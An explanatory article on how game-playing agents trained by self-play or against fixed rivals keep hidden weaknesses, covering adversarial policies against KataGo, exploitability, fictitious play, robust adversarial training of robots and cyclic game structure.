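# Hidden weaknesses in game-playing agents trained against a rival

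## Training against an opponent and measuring the result

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learn by playing against a rival, usually a copy of themselves. A program trained this way can win almost every game and still blunder badly against an opponent unlike any it met in training. For example, KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, beats human professionals. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that defeated KataGo in more than 97% of games, though most amateur players can beat that opponent.

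### Games, policies and rewards

A two-player game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is always the other's loss. In chess or Go, for example, if a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero.

The *agent* is the program that plays the game. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next move from what it observes. The rule may involve chance, such as playing rock half the time. A *reward* is a number the agent receives for an outcome. In Go, it normally comes only at the end of the game. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward the agent can expect, without needing examples of correct moves.

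From the agent's side of the board, the opponent is simply part of the environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, expresses this with a formula that, in slightly simplified notation, reads:

Pr(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b opp(b | s) · Pr(s′ | s, a, b)

Here s is the current position, a is the agent's move, b is a possible reply, s′ is the position that follows, and opp(b | s) is the probability that the opponent chooses b. If the training opponent never chooses a particular reply, that probability is zero, and positions that only that reply can produce never arise during training. The agent then receives no reward, good or bad, for its play in them. Its play there would depend on chance and on what carries over from positions it has seen.

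An error in such a place is a *hidden weakness*, meaning that the training opponents do not trigger it but some other opponent can with legal moves.

### Three ways of training against a rival

The simplest arrangement is to train an agent against one fixed opponent, so that it learns whatever beats that opponent. Because the opponent never changes, the problem is the same as learning to act alone in a stable environment, and standard reinforcement learning methods apply (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, *Approximate Exploitability*, 2020).

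Researchers also use this arrangement to attack a trained agent. They freeze the agent, called the *victim*, so that it no longer learns, and train a new opponent, the *adversary*, against it. The adversary's policy is called an *adversarial policy*. The adversary that beat KataGo was trained this way. Wang and colleagues trained it only on its own moves in games against the frozen KataGo, because they wanted it to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

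In *self-play*, an agent trains against its current self or earlier versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). This provides an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage without a human expert, but the opponent shares the agent's habits. Murphy warns that training only against the current version can lead to overfitting, where the policy is too closely fitted to one opponent. Storing past versions and choosing opponents from them reduces the problem.

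*Adversarial training* begins after someone has found an attack. Developers add the adversary, or positions from its games, to the agent's training so that the agent learns from its losses. This is the most direct way to repair a known error, but the new games contain only the errors that this adversary can provoke.

### The AlphaZero training loop

Most of the Go experiments involve programs that learn the way AlphaZero does. AlphaZero is a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It started from random play, given only the rules (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). KataGo uses a refined version of the same training loop, which runs as follows.

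1. A neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p(a) for each possible move a. The other is a value v, an estimate of the final result on the scale from −1 to +1. At the start of training the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are worthless.

2. Before each move, the program looks ahead with a *tree search*. It follows many lines of play from the current position, and at every step in a line it picks the move with the highest value of Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Q(a) is the average result the search has found behind the move so far. N(a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N is the total for the position, and c is a constant. A move that the network rates highly therefore gets an early look, and the bonus shrinks each time the search returns to it. When a line reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates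 its value and the search passes the estimate back to the moves that led there.

3. The search turns its counts into improved move probabilities, m(a). *Visits* count the positions examined per move. If 600 of 800 visits went to one move, 150 to another and 50 to a third, the improved probabilities are about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends.

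4. The rules of the game give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.

5. Training then adjusts the network to make the following quantity smaller: (z − v)² − Σ_a m(a) · log p(a), plus a small penalty on large parameters. The squared difference grows when the value estimate was far from the actual result. The sum grows when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. New games use the updated network, and the loop starts again.

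The loop works because looking ahead usually gives better moves than the network's first guess. A network that learns to imitate the search then guides the next search better. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, each on 4,096 positions. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time, after four hours.

Self-play can leave weaknesses hidden because the same network supplies both players' moves in the training games and predicts the opponent's replies during the search. If the network gives a strong reply a very low probability, the search will visit it only a few times. If its evaluation of the resulting position is also wrong, a short search may never correct the error.

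After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. This shows only how well it plays against Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues observe that match results give only a relative ranking, which can change with the set of agents taking part. Measuring an agent's worst-case performance requires a different method.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

The *best response* to a fixed policy is the policy that scores highest against it. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also carries a guarantee: on average its owner receives at least a certain score, whatever the opponent does. That score is the *game value*, v*:

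v* = max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of v(π₁, π₂) ]

Here v(π₁, π₂) is the average score of a player with policy π₁ against an opponent with policy π₂. The formula describes a player who picks the policy with the best worst case. *Exploitability* measures how far a given policy π falls short of that standard:

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where b(π) is the opponent's best response to π. An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can push the policy below the game value. When the two players have different roles, such as moving first and second, researchers usually average the shortfall over both.

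Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The rules and payoffs are the same for both players, so the game's value is 0. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose each action with probability 1/3.

Suppose a policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who always plays paper, it loses with rock, ties with paper and wins with scissors, so its average score is −0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = −0.3. Against constant rock it scores 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, and against constant scissors 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. An opponent who mixes these actions gets only a weighted average of the three results, so constant paper is the best response and the exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3.

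| Policy | Against itself | Against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% rock, 30% paper, 20% scissors | 0 | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.3 |
| Constant rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

Every policy in the table averages 0 against itself, whether its exploitability is zero or the maximum. This must happen in a game that treats both players alike, so an even score in self-play is no evidence that a policy is hard to exploit. Training results against a fixed opponent can be even more misleading. An agent trained against an opponent that always plays scissors will learn to always play rock and win every training game, but its exploitability will be 1, the worst possible.

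Constant paper wins an average of 0.3 per game against the mixed policy, but it is still a very poor policy because constant scissors beats it every time. Results in this game are *non-transitive*: paper beats rock, rock beats scissors, and scissors beats paper. The Go result has the same form. KataGo beats professionals, its adversary beats KataGo, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, so a player can beat a strong opponent without being strong itself.

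A player with low exploitability is poor at detecting weaknesses in others. Timbers and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy only ties on average with an opponent that always plays rock, even though that opponent is trivially easy to beat. They showed the same problem in Leduc poker, a card game small enough for exact calculation. A player very close to equilibrium won 0.72 units a game from an agent trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. A best response would have won about 2.4, so the near-equilibrium player inflicted only about 30% of the possible loss.

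Exploitability also does not fully describe a player's strength. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so both have the highest possible exploitability. But the winning line against the strong program is harder to find, and they propose measuring that difficulty by how much training an adversary needs. In games as large as Go, nobody can compute an exact best response, and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

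### Weaknesses created and weaknesses left in place

Training against a rival may create hidden weaknesses, or it may only fail to remove them. A new Go network plays at random and makes errors nearly everywhere. Training corrects the errors that its opponents punish, and the hidden weaknesses may just be the errors that are left. But training might also make the agent worse in some positions, either because it specialises against one opponent or because it loses skills that it no longer needs in its games. Wider and longer training should steadily reduce the weaknesses if they are leftover errors, but if training creates them, a longer run could add new ones while it removes the old.

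Rock-paper-scissors shows that training against an opponent can create a weakness. A beginner who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0, and training against constant scissors raises it to 1. Go does not allow such a simple comparison, because a random player already loses to practically everyone and its exploitability has no room to rise. In Leduc poker, the exact figures are ambiguous. The trained agent had an exploitability of 2.39, against 2.37 for random play, which could mean that it kept the beginner's errors or that it exchanged them for others.

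The comparison therefore has to track particular errors, which is possible with copies of the network saved at different stages of training. If an early copy handles a position correctly and a later copy gets it wrong, training has created the weakness, or at least brought it back. If every copy gets the position wrong, training has left the weakness in place. Timbers and colleagues' own version of AlphaZero misjudged certain nearly full Go boards at the end of the game. Their best guess was that the program had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play and had since forgotten that they led to a loss.

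Wang and colleagues ran their adversary against several saved copies of KataGo. The attack that beat the latest network also worked well against a copy from about a quarter of the way through training, but did not work well against a much earlier one. This suggests, but does not prove, that the weakness appeared after the earliest of these copies was saved. That copy may have escaped because it played differently and never entered the dangerous position, in which case its success is not evidence that it could have handled the position. Placing each copy directly in that position would show whether it could.

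Controlled comparisons provide a second type of evidence. Researchers can train otherwise identical agents with different opponents, or with no opponent, for example by imitating recorded human games, and then train a new adversary against each agent with the same computing budget. If only the agents trained against a rival show the weakness, training against a rival is the likely cause. If all of them show it, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the design of the network.

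After adversarial training, researchers can also attack the repaired agent again and try the new attack on the version from before the repair. An attack that defeats both versions exploits a weakness the repair missed, while one that defeats only the repaired version suggests that the repair introduced the weakness. When KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, the original adversary almost stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won again with a slightly different form of the same attack. This suggests that the repair missed an existing weakness, although only testing the new adversary against the unrepaired network could rule out the possibility that the repair introduced a new one.

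## What an agent learns from a single fixed opponent

Against a fixed opponent, a game becomes a one-player problem, because the opponent's reply probabilities never change, like those of the dice in backgammon. Researchers call such a problem a *Markov decision process*. Its solution is the best response to that one opponent.

That solution may depend on the opponent's habits. Suppose the agent can either play safe and draw, for a score of 0, or set a trap. The trap wins unless the opponent finds one particular reply, in which case the agent loses. If the opponent finds that reply with probability q, the trap's average score is:

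(1 − q) · (+1) + q · (−1) = 1 − 2q

Setting the trap is the better choice whenever the opponent finds the reply less than half the time. Against a training opponent that finds it 10% of the time, the trap averages +0.8, so a successful learner will set it every time. Against a new opponent that always finds the reply, the same policy averages −1. The training score doesn't reflect this weakness because it covers only games against the training opponent.

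In this example, training creates the weakness. A beginner who picked one of the two moves at random would average −0.5 against the stranger, and the trained agent does worse. Training against a fixed opponent can also leave a beginner's errors uncorrected in positions that the opponent's replies never produce.

### Perfect, fallible and random trainers

In *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, Epstein (1994) studied how the choice of training opponent affected Hoyle, a program that learns two-player board games in which both players see the whole position. Hoyle trained against opponents that played perfectly, made errors or moved at random, and also against itself. Epstein then measured how well it played.

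Training against a perfect player was too narrow for Hoyle because it repeatedly led the program through the same few lines of play. The moves were excellent, but they prepared Hoyle poorly for the variations it would meet in other games. A perfect player never blunders, so a program that trains only against one gets no practice in punishing an opponent's errors or handling the unfamiliar positions they produce.

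Random moves add variety, but Epstein found them unreliable as preparation, probably because they seldom lead to the particular positions that matter against a competent player. A program that directed its own training could also overlook important situations. "Lesson and practice" training worked particularly well. In it, Hoyle learned from an expert and then used its own knowledge to explore variations. Epstein concluded that a learner needs broad experience of play at many levels, which either the game itself or the trainer has to supply.

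Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in neural networks trained beside a random partner. Their simulated robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved nearby. Neither could cross the road between them, so the human could influence the robot only through what the robot observed. The robot earned 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for delivering it, up to a total of 6, and lost 0.005 points per time step, for at most 500 steps. Lim and Soh trained five robots for 800,000 steps each, beside a simulated human that acted at random. All five learned to score close to the maximum.

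They then froze each robot and trained three adversaries against it. Each adversary controlled the human and gained whatever the robot lost. The robots' average scores fell by as much as 126%. (A fall of more than 100% is possible because a robot that never finishes loses 2.5 points to the time penalty.) Typically, the human stayed in a small area near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving. The human's position was irrelevant to the task, but the robots' networks had not learned to ignore it.

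Some adversaries also worked against robots they had not trained against. One robot lost 6.05 points on average to an adversary trained against a different robot, so robots with the same kind of training partner could share a weakness.

Lim and Soh next trained robots beside a new human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another, and so covered much more of the map. These robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points against every adversary. This suggests that the first robots froze because they had too little practice with the human in unusual places. But Lim and Soh do not say whether they trained fresh adversaries against the new robots. If they reused the old ones, a new attack might still succeed.

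### Swapping partners between training runs

In many experiments, two agents start from scratch and learn at the same time, each treating the other as part of its environment. This is called *independent reinforcement learning*. The opponent is no longer fixed, but each agent still meets only one other player and the habits that player develops.

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much such agents depend on their training partners. They ran the same training several times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in a run. Each run produced one policy for player 1 and one for player 2. The researchers then paired every player 1 with every player 2, including those from other runs, and averaged each pair's combined score over 100 episodes.

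Let D̄ be the average for pairs that trained together and Ō the average for pairs from different runs. The average proportional loss is:

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

On the smallest map in a game called laser tag, pairs of agents that had trained together scored 30.44, while pairs that had not scored 20.03, about a third less ((30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 0.342). All the agents had trained under identical conditions. Lanctot and colleagues call this dependence on the training partner *joint-policy correlation*.

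| Game and map | Trained together (D̄) | Partners swapped (Ō) | Published loss (R₋) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 0.625 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 |
| Gathering, field | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind, merge | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.022 |

The figure for small3 does not match the two averages beside it, which give a loss of 0.607, but the other four figures match theirs. With either figure, the loss in laser tag grows with map size. The agents see only 17 spaces ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind, so the other player is more often out of sight on a larger map. An agent may then rely on its old partner's usual movements, which an unfamiliar player does not follow.

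None of these games is zero-sum. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. The target then jumps to a starting position but loses no points. In gathering, the agents collect apples worth one point each and compete only for the supply of apples. Pathfind is fully cooperative, since both agents score a point when both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that swapping partners did little harm in gathering and pathfind because those tasks need no coordination.

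A lower combined score in laser tag means that the two agents made fewer successful tags in total. It does not show that one beat the other, so the drop in score does not measure exploitability. The unfamiliar opponents were also not trained to exploit their opponents' weaknesses. The experiment shows that a policy can depend heavily on one partner's habits, but not whether an adversary could exploit that dependence. To reduce the dependence, Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles, an algorithm that trains agents against mixtures of policies.

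### An opponent that pushes the robot

Engineers sometimes add an opponent to a task that has none, hoping to make the agent more robust. A controller trained in a simulator may fail on a real robot that is slightly heavier or walks on a more slippery floor. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats such differences as extra forces on the robot. In its method, RARL, a second agent learns to apply the forces that disrupt the robot most.

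The game between the two is zero-sum. Whenever the learner receives a reward r, for example for moving forward, the adversary receives −r. Both begin with random parameters, and training alternates between them:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the learner against it.
2. Freeze the learner and train the adversary against it.
3. Repeat both steps until the policies settle.

Each of the first two steps is a one-player problem. Pinto and colleagues warn that a learner could overfit to a fixed adversary, so they keep training the adversary too.

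They also limit where the adversary can push. For example, it can apply force only to the foot of a one-legged hopping robot, or to both feet of a two-legged walker. The size of the force matters too, since an adversary that is too strong can prevent the learner from achieving anything. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that in RARL the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, which leads to overly aggressive forces and unstable training. It proposes dividing the robot's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, so that the adversary gains nothing from a harder push unless it does enough extra damage.

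Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with RARL and 50 without an adversary. Even with no disturbance at test time, the RARL policies had higher average rewards on all four of the harder tasks. RARL's best policy outscored the best policy trained without an adversary for the walker (5,854 against 5,418) and for the half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner (5,444 against 5,093). But it scored slightly less for the hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and for a swimming robot (354 against 358). When Pinto and colleagues changed the robots' mass or the friction, the RARL policies generally performed better.

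"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) also tested the finished policies by freezing them and training new adversaries against them. The RARL policies again did better than the baseline policies, but the baseline policies had been trained without an adversary. The result therefore shows that RARL gave more protection than no adversarial training, but not how much weakness remained.

### One adversary or several

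Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that training against a single adversary can leave an agent vulnerable to other adversaries and may even make it less robust. They give the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the adversary follows a fixed, predictable rule, the robot can learn exactly which way to push back. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing and may fall over.

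An example with invented scores shows why training against several adversaries might help. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it leans into the wind, −1 if it leans the wrong way, and 0.5 if it walks carefully without leaning. Against a constant north wind, leaning north is best. But if half the training episodes have a constant north wind and half a constant south wind, and the robot cannot tell which it will face, leaning either way averages 0, so walking carefully is best.

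The robot has to learn that a strong wind may persist from either side. It would not learn this from a single adversary that chose a new direction at random at every moment, because the adversary's pushes would tend to cancel out.

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained each robot against a population of adversaries with different random starting parameters. At the start of each episode, the program picked one adversary, each with equal probability. The robot learned from every episode, while each adversary learned only from the episodes it took part in. If the robot specialised against one adversary, another could learn to exploit the resulting weakness. The adversaries altered the robot's motor commands by up to 0.25 in either direction, on a scale from −1 to +1, rather than pushing on chosen points of its body.

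Vinitsky and colleagues tested for overfitting by swapping adversaries between training runs, much as Lanctot and colleagues had swapped partners. Robots trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs. Robots trained against three adversaries generally coped with ones they had not trained against.

This is good evidence that one adversary was not enough, but the comparison with three is harder to interpret. Total training time was the same in both cases, so each of the three adversaries had less practice and may have been weaker. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point to the robots' better results in other tests. They also report no swaps for robots trained without an adversary. Those robots might have done just as badly, which would mean that training against one adversary failed to remove the weakness rather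 than caused it.

Vinitsky and colleagues' second experiment does include robots trained without an adversary, and it measures how well each robot copes with changes in mass and friction. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs. They used the "tuning" tests to choose training settings and saved the "held-out" tests, which have new combinations of friction, for the end. The last column is for *domain randomization*, in which the robot trains with randomly varied mass and friction and no adversary.

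| Robot and tests | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, tuning | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, tuning | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, tuning | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
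| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

These figures are little evidence that training against a single adversary makes a robot worse. Such training lowered the average in two of the six rows, by 7.4% for the hopper and 1.2% for the half-cheetah, both in the tuning tests. In the held-out tests, it almost doubled the hopper's score. But the tests vary only mass and friction, so they might miss a weakness that a hostile opponent could find.

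The case for training against a population of adversaries is stronger, although the benefit depends on the robot. For the ant, a four-legged robot, five adversaries did no better than one in the held-out tests. The hopper's large gain came from only five of the eight held-out tests. In the other three, hoppers trained against three adversaries scored about 600, while those trained without an adversary scored 550 to 560. Hoppers trained with domain randomization scored at least 1,660 in those three tests.

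Adding more adversaries did not always help. The hopper's held-out score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined as it grew to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary got too little training, but they did not establish the cause.

The weak results with one adversary also conflict with the benefits that Pinto and colleagues reported. Vinitsky and colleagues think this may be because Pinto's team chose by hand where the adversary could push, but they did not test this explanation. It is therefore unclear how much protection a well-designed single adversary can provide.

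Swapping adversaries between runs is also a fairly mild test, because none of those adversaries trained against the robot it now faces. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) describes a harder test, which trains adversaries to minimise each finished policy's reward. Robots that had trained mainly against the most damaging members of a population did better in this test than robots trained by Vinitsky's method, which gives every adversary equal weight. In the same experiments, RARL with one adversary coped relatively well with random noise in the robot's actions, so resistance to noise is poor evidence of resistance to a trained adversary.

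### Sampling older opponents

When two agents learn by playing against each other, their older versions are an easy source of varied opponents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tested whether older versions make better training opponents than the latest version alone. Their agents controlled simulated robots in a sumo contest.

Bansal and colleagues trained four agents, each with a different value of δ, against opponents picked at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version. After 1,000 versions, δ = 1 always gives the latest one, δ = 0.8 gives versions 800 to 1,000, δ = 0.5 gives versions 500 to 1,000, and δ = 0 gives the whole history. When the four agents played each other, the one trained only against the latest opponent did worst.

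Very old opponents are more useful in some cases than in others. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant that moves at random can still be a good opponent in a small arena, while a humanoid robot that moves at random cannot stand and loses within a few steps. An agent can learn little from such short games.

A later paper, *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), found no clear advantage in training against older opponents. It compared training against the latest opponent, the best past opponent and a random past opponent in RoboSumo, another simulated sumo game. When the resulting agents played each other, their average win rates were all between 0.493 and 0.507. The benefit that Bansal and colleagues observed may therefore depend on the particular robots or training method.

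Both experiments matched the trained agents only against each other, so neither measured how well they would play against an adversary trained to beat them. Other researchers later trained adversaries that beat agents from Bansal and colleagues' work. Older versions exploit errors that the latest version no longer exploits. But they all come from the same line of training, and if none of them ever makes a certain move, sampling more of them gives the agent no practice against it.

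## Why self-play can leave weaknesses in place

Self-play is not guaranteed to remove every weakness from a Go or chess program. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, but the proof depends on conditions that these programs do not meet. They do expect self-play to find most of the easy exploits, because a copy of the agent gains from every error it can punish.

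### Fictitious play

The best-known idealised version of self-play is *fictitious play*, which Brown introduced in 1951. Two players play the same game repeatedly, and in each round each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far, treats those frequencies as the opponent's policy, and plays the best response. Robinson proved in the same year that in a two-player zero-sum game the frequencies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

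Yuanhao Wang (2025) works through the case of rock-paper-scissors in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. Both players start with rock and break ties in the same way, so they always choose the same action. They play rock once, paper three times and scissors five times, then rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. The table gives the counts at the end of four of these cycles and the resulting exploitability.

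| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 | 1 |
| 36 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 | 1 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 | 1 |

Only the players' average play over the whole history becomes safe. At any moment, they are repeating a single action, and an opponent could beat them every time by knowing what it is. After 90,000 rounds, they are about to play rock 601 times in a row.

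Convergence can also be very slow. In this game, exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every two-player zero-sum game. Yuanhao Wang disproved this with a game where each player has ten actions and halving the exploitability takes eight times as many rounds.

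Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. For every whole number k of 2 or more, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which exploitability after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t^(1/k). Halving exploitability takes 2^k times as many rounds, which is 256 times as many in their game with 76 actions per player (k = 8). They designed these games to be slow, and nobody has shown that Go behaves like them. Still, we can infer little from a proof of eventual convergence about how exploitable a program is after any particular amount of training.

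### Where Go programs depart from the proof

| | Fictitious play | Self-play in an AlphaZero-style program |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Two players, zero-sum | Two players, zero-sum |
| Learning step | Exact best response | Small adjustment to a network, based on a sample of games |
| Opponent | Average of the whole history | Current network |
| Finished policy | Average of the whole history | Latest network, with search |
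| Duration | Guarantee holds in the limit | Finite number of games |

Go and chess meet only the condition in the first row. It matters because fictitious play does not always converge to an equilibrium in other kinds of games, as Abernethy and colleagues note.

The exact best response is probably the hardest condition to meet. In rock-paper-scissors, a player can read the payoff of every action from a table, including actions that nobody has played yet. In a game with many moves, the equivalent of an action is a complete plan for what to do in every position. Even noughts and crosses has more than 10^567 plans that differ in behaviour, according to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020). A Go program cannot list and compare all its plans, so it can only estimate which moves are good from the games it has played.

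AlphaZero does some averaging, because it trains on a store of recent games as well as the newest ones. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes this store as having a fixed size, so old games eventually drop out. Other methods stay closer to the proof. Neural fictitious self-play, for example, trains one network to respond to the opponent and another to imitate the agent's average past behaviour, but it still has to estimate its best responses from sampled games.

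### Cycling and forgetting

Developers often take it as progress when each new version of a program beats the last. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on this assumption, which holds only if the game is transitive. They call a game *transitive* if every policy v has a rating f(v) and the score of v against w is simply the difference in ratings:

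φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a *transitive* game, a policy that beats the latest version also beats every version that the latest one can beat. In a *cyclic* game, every policy's average score against the whole population is zero, so a policy that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every zero-sum game that treats both players alike is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

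*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate the split. A policy's rating is its average score against the population, and the cyclic part is whatever part of the scores the differences in rating don't explain. Suppose a program has had three versions. Version 2 beats version 1 by 0.7 points a game on average, version 3 beats version 2 by 0.7, and version 1 beats version 3 by 0.1. If each average includes the version's score of 0 against itself, the ratings are −0.2, 0 and +0.2.

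| Pairing | Actual score | Difference in rating | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 against version 1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Version 3 against version 2 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Version 3 against version 1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

Each version of the program clearly beats the one before it and has a higher rating. But version 3 can no longer beat version 1, as version 2 could. If these were the only policies available, the best response to version 3 would be version 1, and the program would repeat the cycle.

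A developer who had only the first two versions could not have predicted this, because ratings of −0.35 and +0.35 would explain their results with no cyclic part left over. Balduzzi and colleagues give the similar example of someone who has seen rock and paper but not scissors, and point out that a policy that seems inferior may belong to a loop that the observer has only partly seen.

Self-play can even make a policy steadily easier to exploit. In Balduzzi and colleagues' *disc game*, each policy is a point in a disc, and the policy at (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against the one at (w₁, w₂). If the disc has a radius of 1, a policy's exploitability equals its distance from the centre, and the policy at the centre ties with every other. Suppose a learner keeps taking small steps in the direction that gains most against its current version. That direction is always at a right angle to the line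 from the centre, so the learner circles the centre and drifts outwards. If each step is a tenth of its distance from the centre, its exploitability doubles about every 140 steps until it reaches the edge, even though each version beats the one before.

Researchers who evolved competing populations of programs had already met similar problems. In 1997, Rosin and Belew proposed keeping a "hall of fame" of past champions as test opponents, so that later generations would still have to beat them. In 2001, Watson and Pollack used agents made of only a few numbers to show that competing populations could get objectively worse while selection continued to favour the winners.

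The evidence of forgetting is weaker in AlphaZero-style programs. Timbers and colleagues suspected forgetting when their program misjudged nearly full Go boards, but they did not check whether earlier copies of the program made the same error.

### Cycles among strong players

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that loops are rare among strong players, at least in games that people enjoy playing, such as Go, chess and StarCraft. If so, cycling would matter less for a program like KataGo. They compare such a game to a spinning top, where height represents overall strength and width represents how many policies of similar strength beat one another in loops. The shape is widest in the middle and narrows towards the best policies. It also narrows towards the worst, because few policies lose to everyone.

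Go provably contains loops of at least 2^1000 policies, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses policies that begin by exchanging identification numbers. Each player encodes its number in the order in which it fills its own half of the board. With 180 points to fill, there are 180! possible orders, which is more than 2^1000. Each policy then looks up in a table which of the two should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, it can contain a loop through all the policies.

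Policies like these are weak because they waste their opening moves and often lose on purpose. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the spinning top narrows among strong players. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on nine games. They created about 1,000 agents per game from two standard search methods, varied how far each agent looked ahead, and included some agents that tried to lose. They computed a Nash equilibrium over all the agents, set aside the agents it included as the first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. The clusters were generally largest at medium strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest agents.

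This is limited evidence about full-sized Go because the Go experiment used a 3×3 board, and even on that board some of the strongest clusters contained more than one agent. More importantly, the agents differed in how well they searched and in their random choices, but none had trained to beat a particular opponent, so the experiments may describe ordinary players correctly and still miss adversaries.

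Wang and colleagues present their KataGo result as evidence against the idea that strong programs are mostly free of loops. KataGo, human players and the adversary form a loop, although KataGo is very strong overall and the adversary is very weak. This contradicts the simplest version of the spinning top, in which every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. In that version, all three would have to share a layer despite their difference in strength.

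Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that real games do not divide so neatly. They make a weaker claim about clusters, that a stronger cluster as a whole does at least as well as a weaker one when each side uses its best mix of members. An individual member of the weaker cluster may still beat an individual member of the stronger one. The Go result is compatible with this claim, but the claim does not guarantee that a single program is safe from weaker opponents.

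Czarnecki and colleagues also note that loops may affect learning algorithms more than people. An algorithm trained to beat a given set of opponents may find a policy that beats them but is very weak against others. The adversary that beat KataGo fits this description.

### What an average leaves out

Developers usually judge a program by its average result against a population of opponents. If the same population was used to split the game, the cyclic part contributes nothing to that average by definition. In the three-version example, the ratings predict that version 3 will beat version 1 by 0.4, but it loses.

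A high average score can also hide a rare defeat. On a scale from −1 to +1, a program that always beats 999 opponents and always loses to one averages 0.998, but its worst result is −1. If the average is s, at most a fraction (1 − s)/2 of the opponents can beat the program every time, which here is one in a thousand. That limit applies only to opponents in the population, and others that beat the program may still be easy to find or train.

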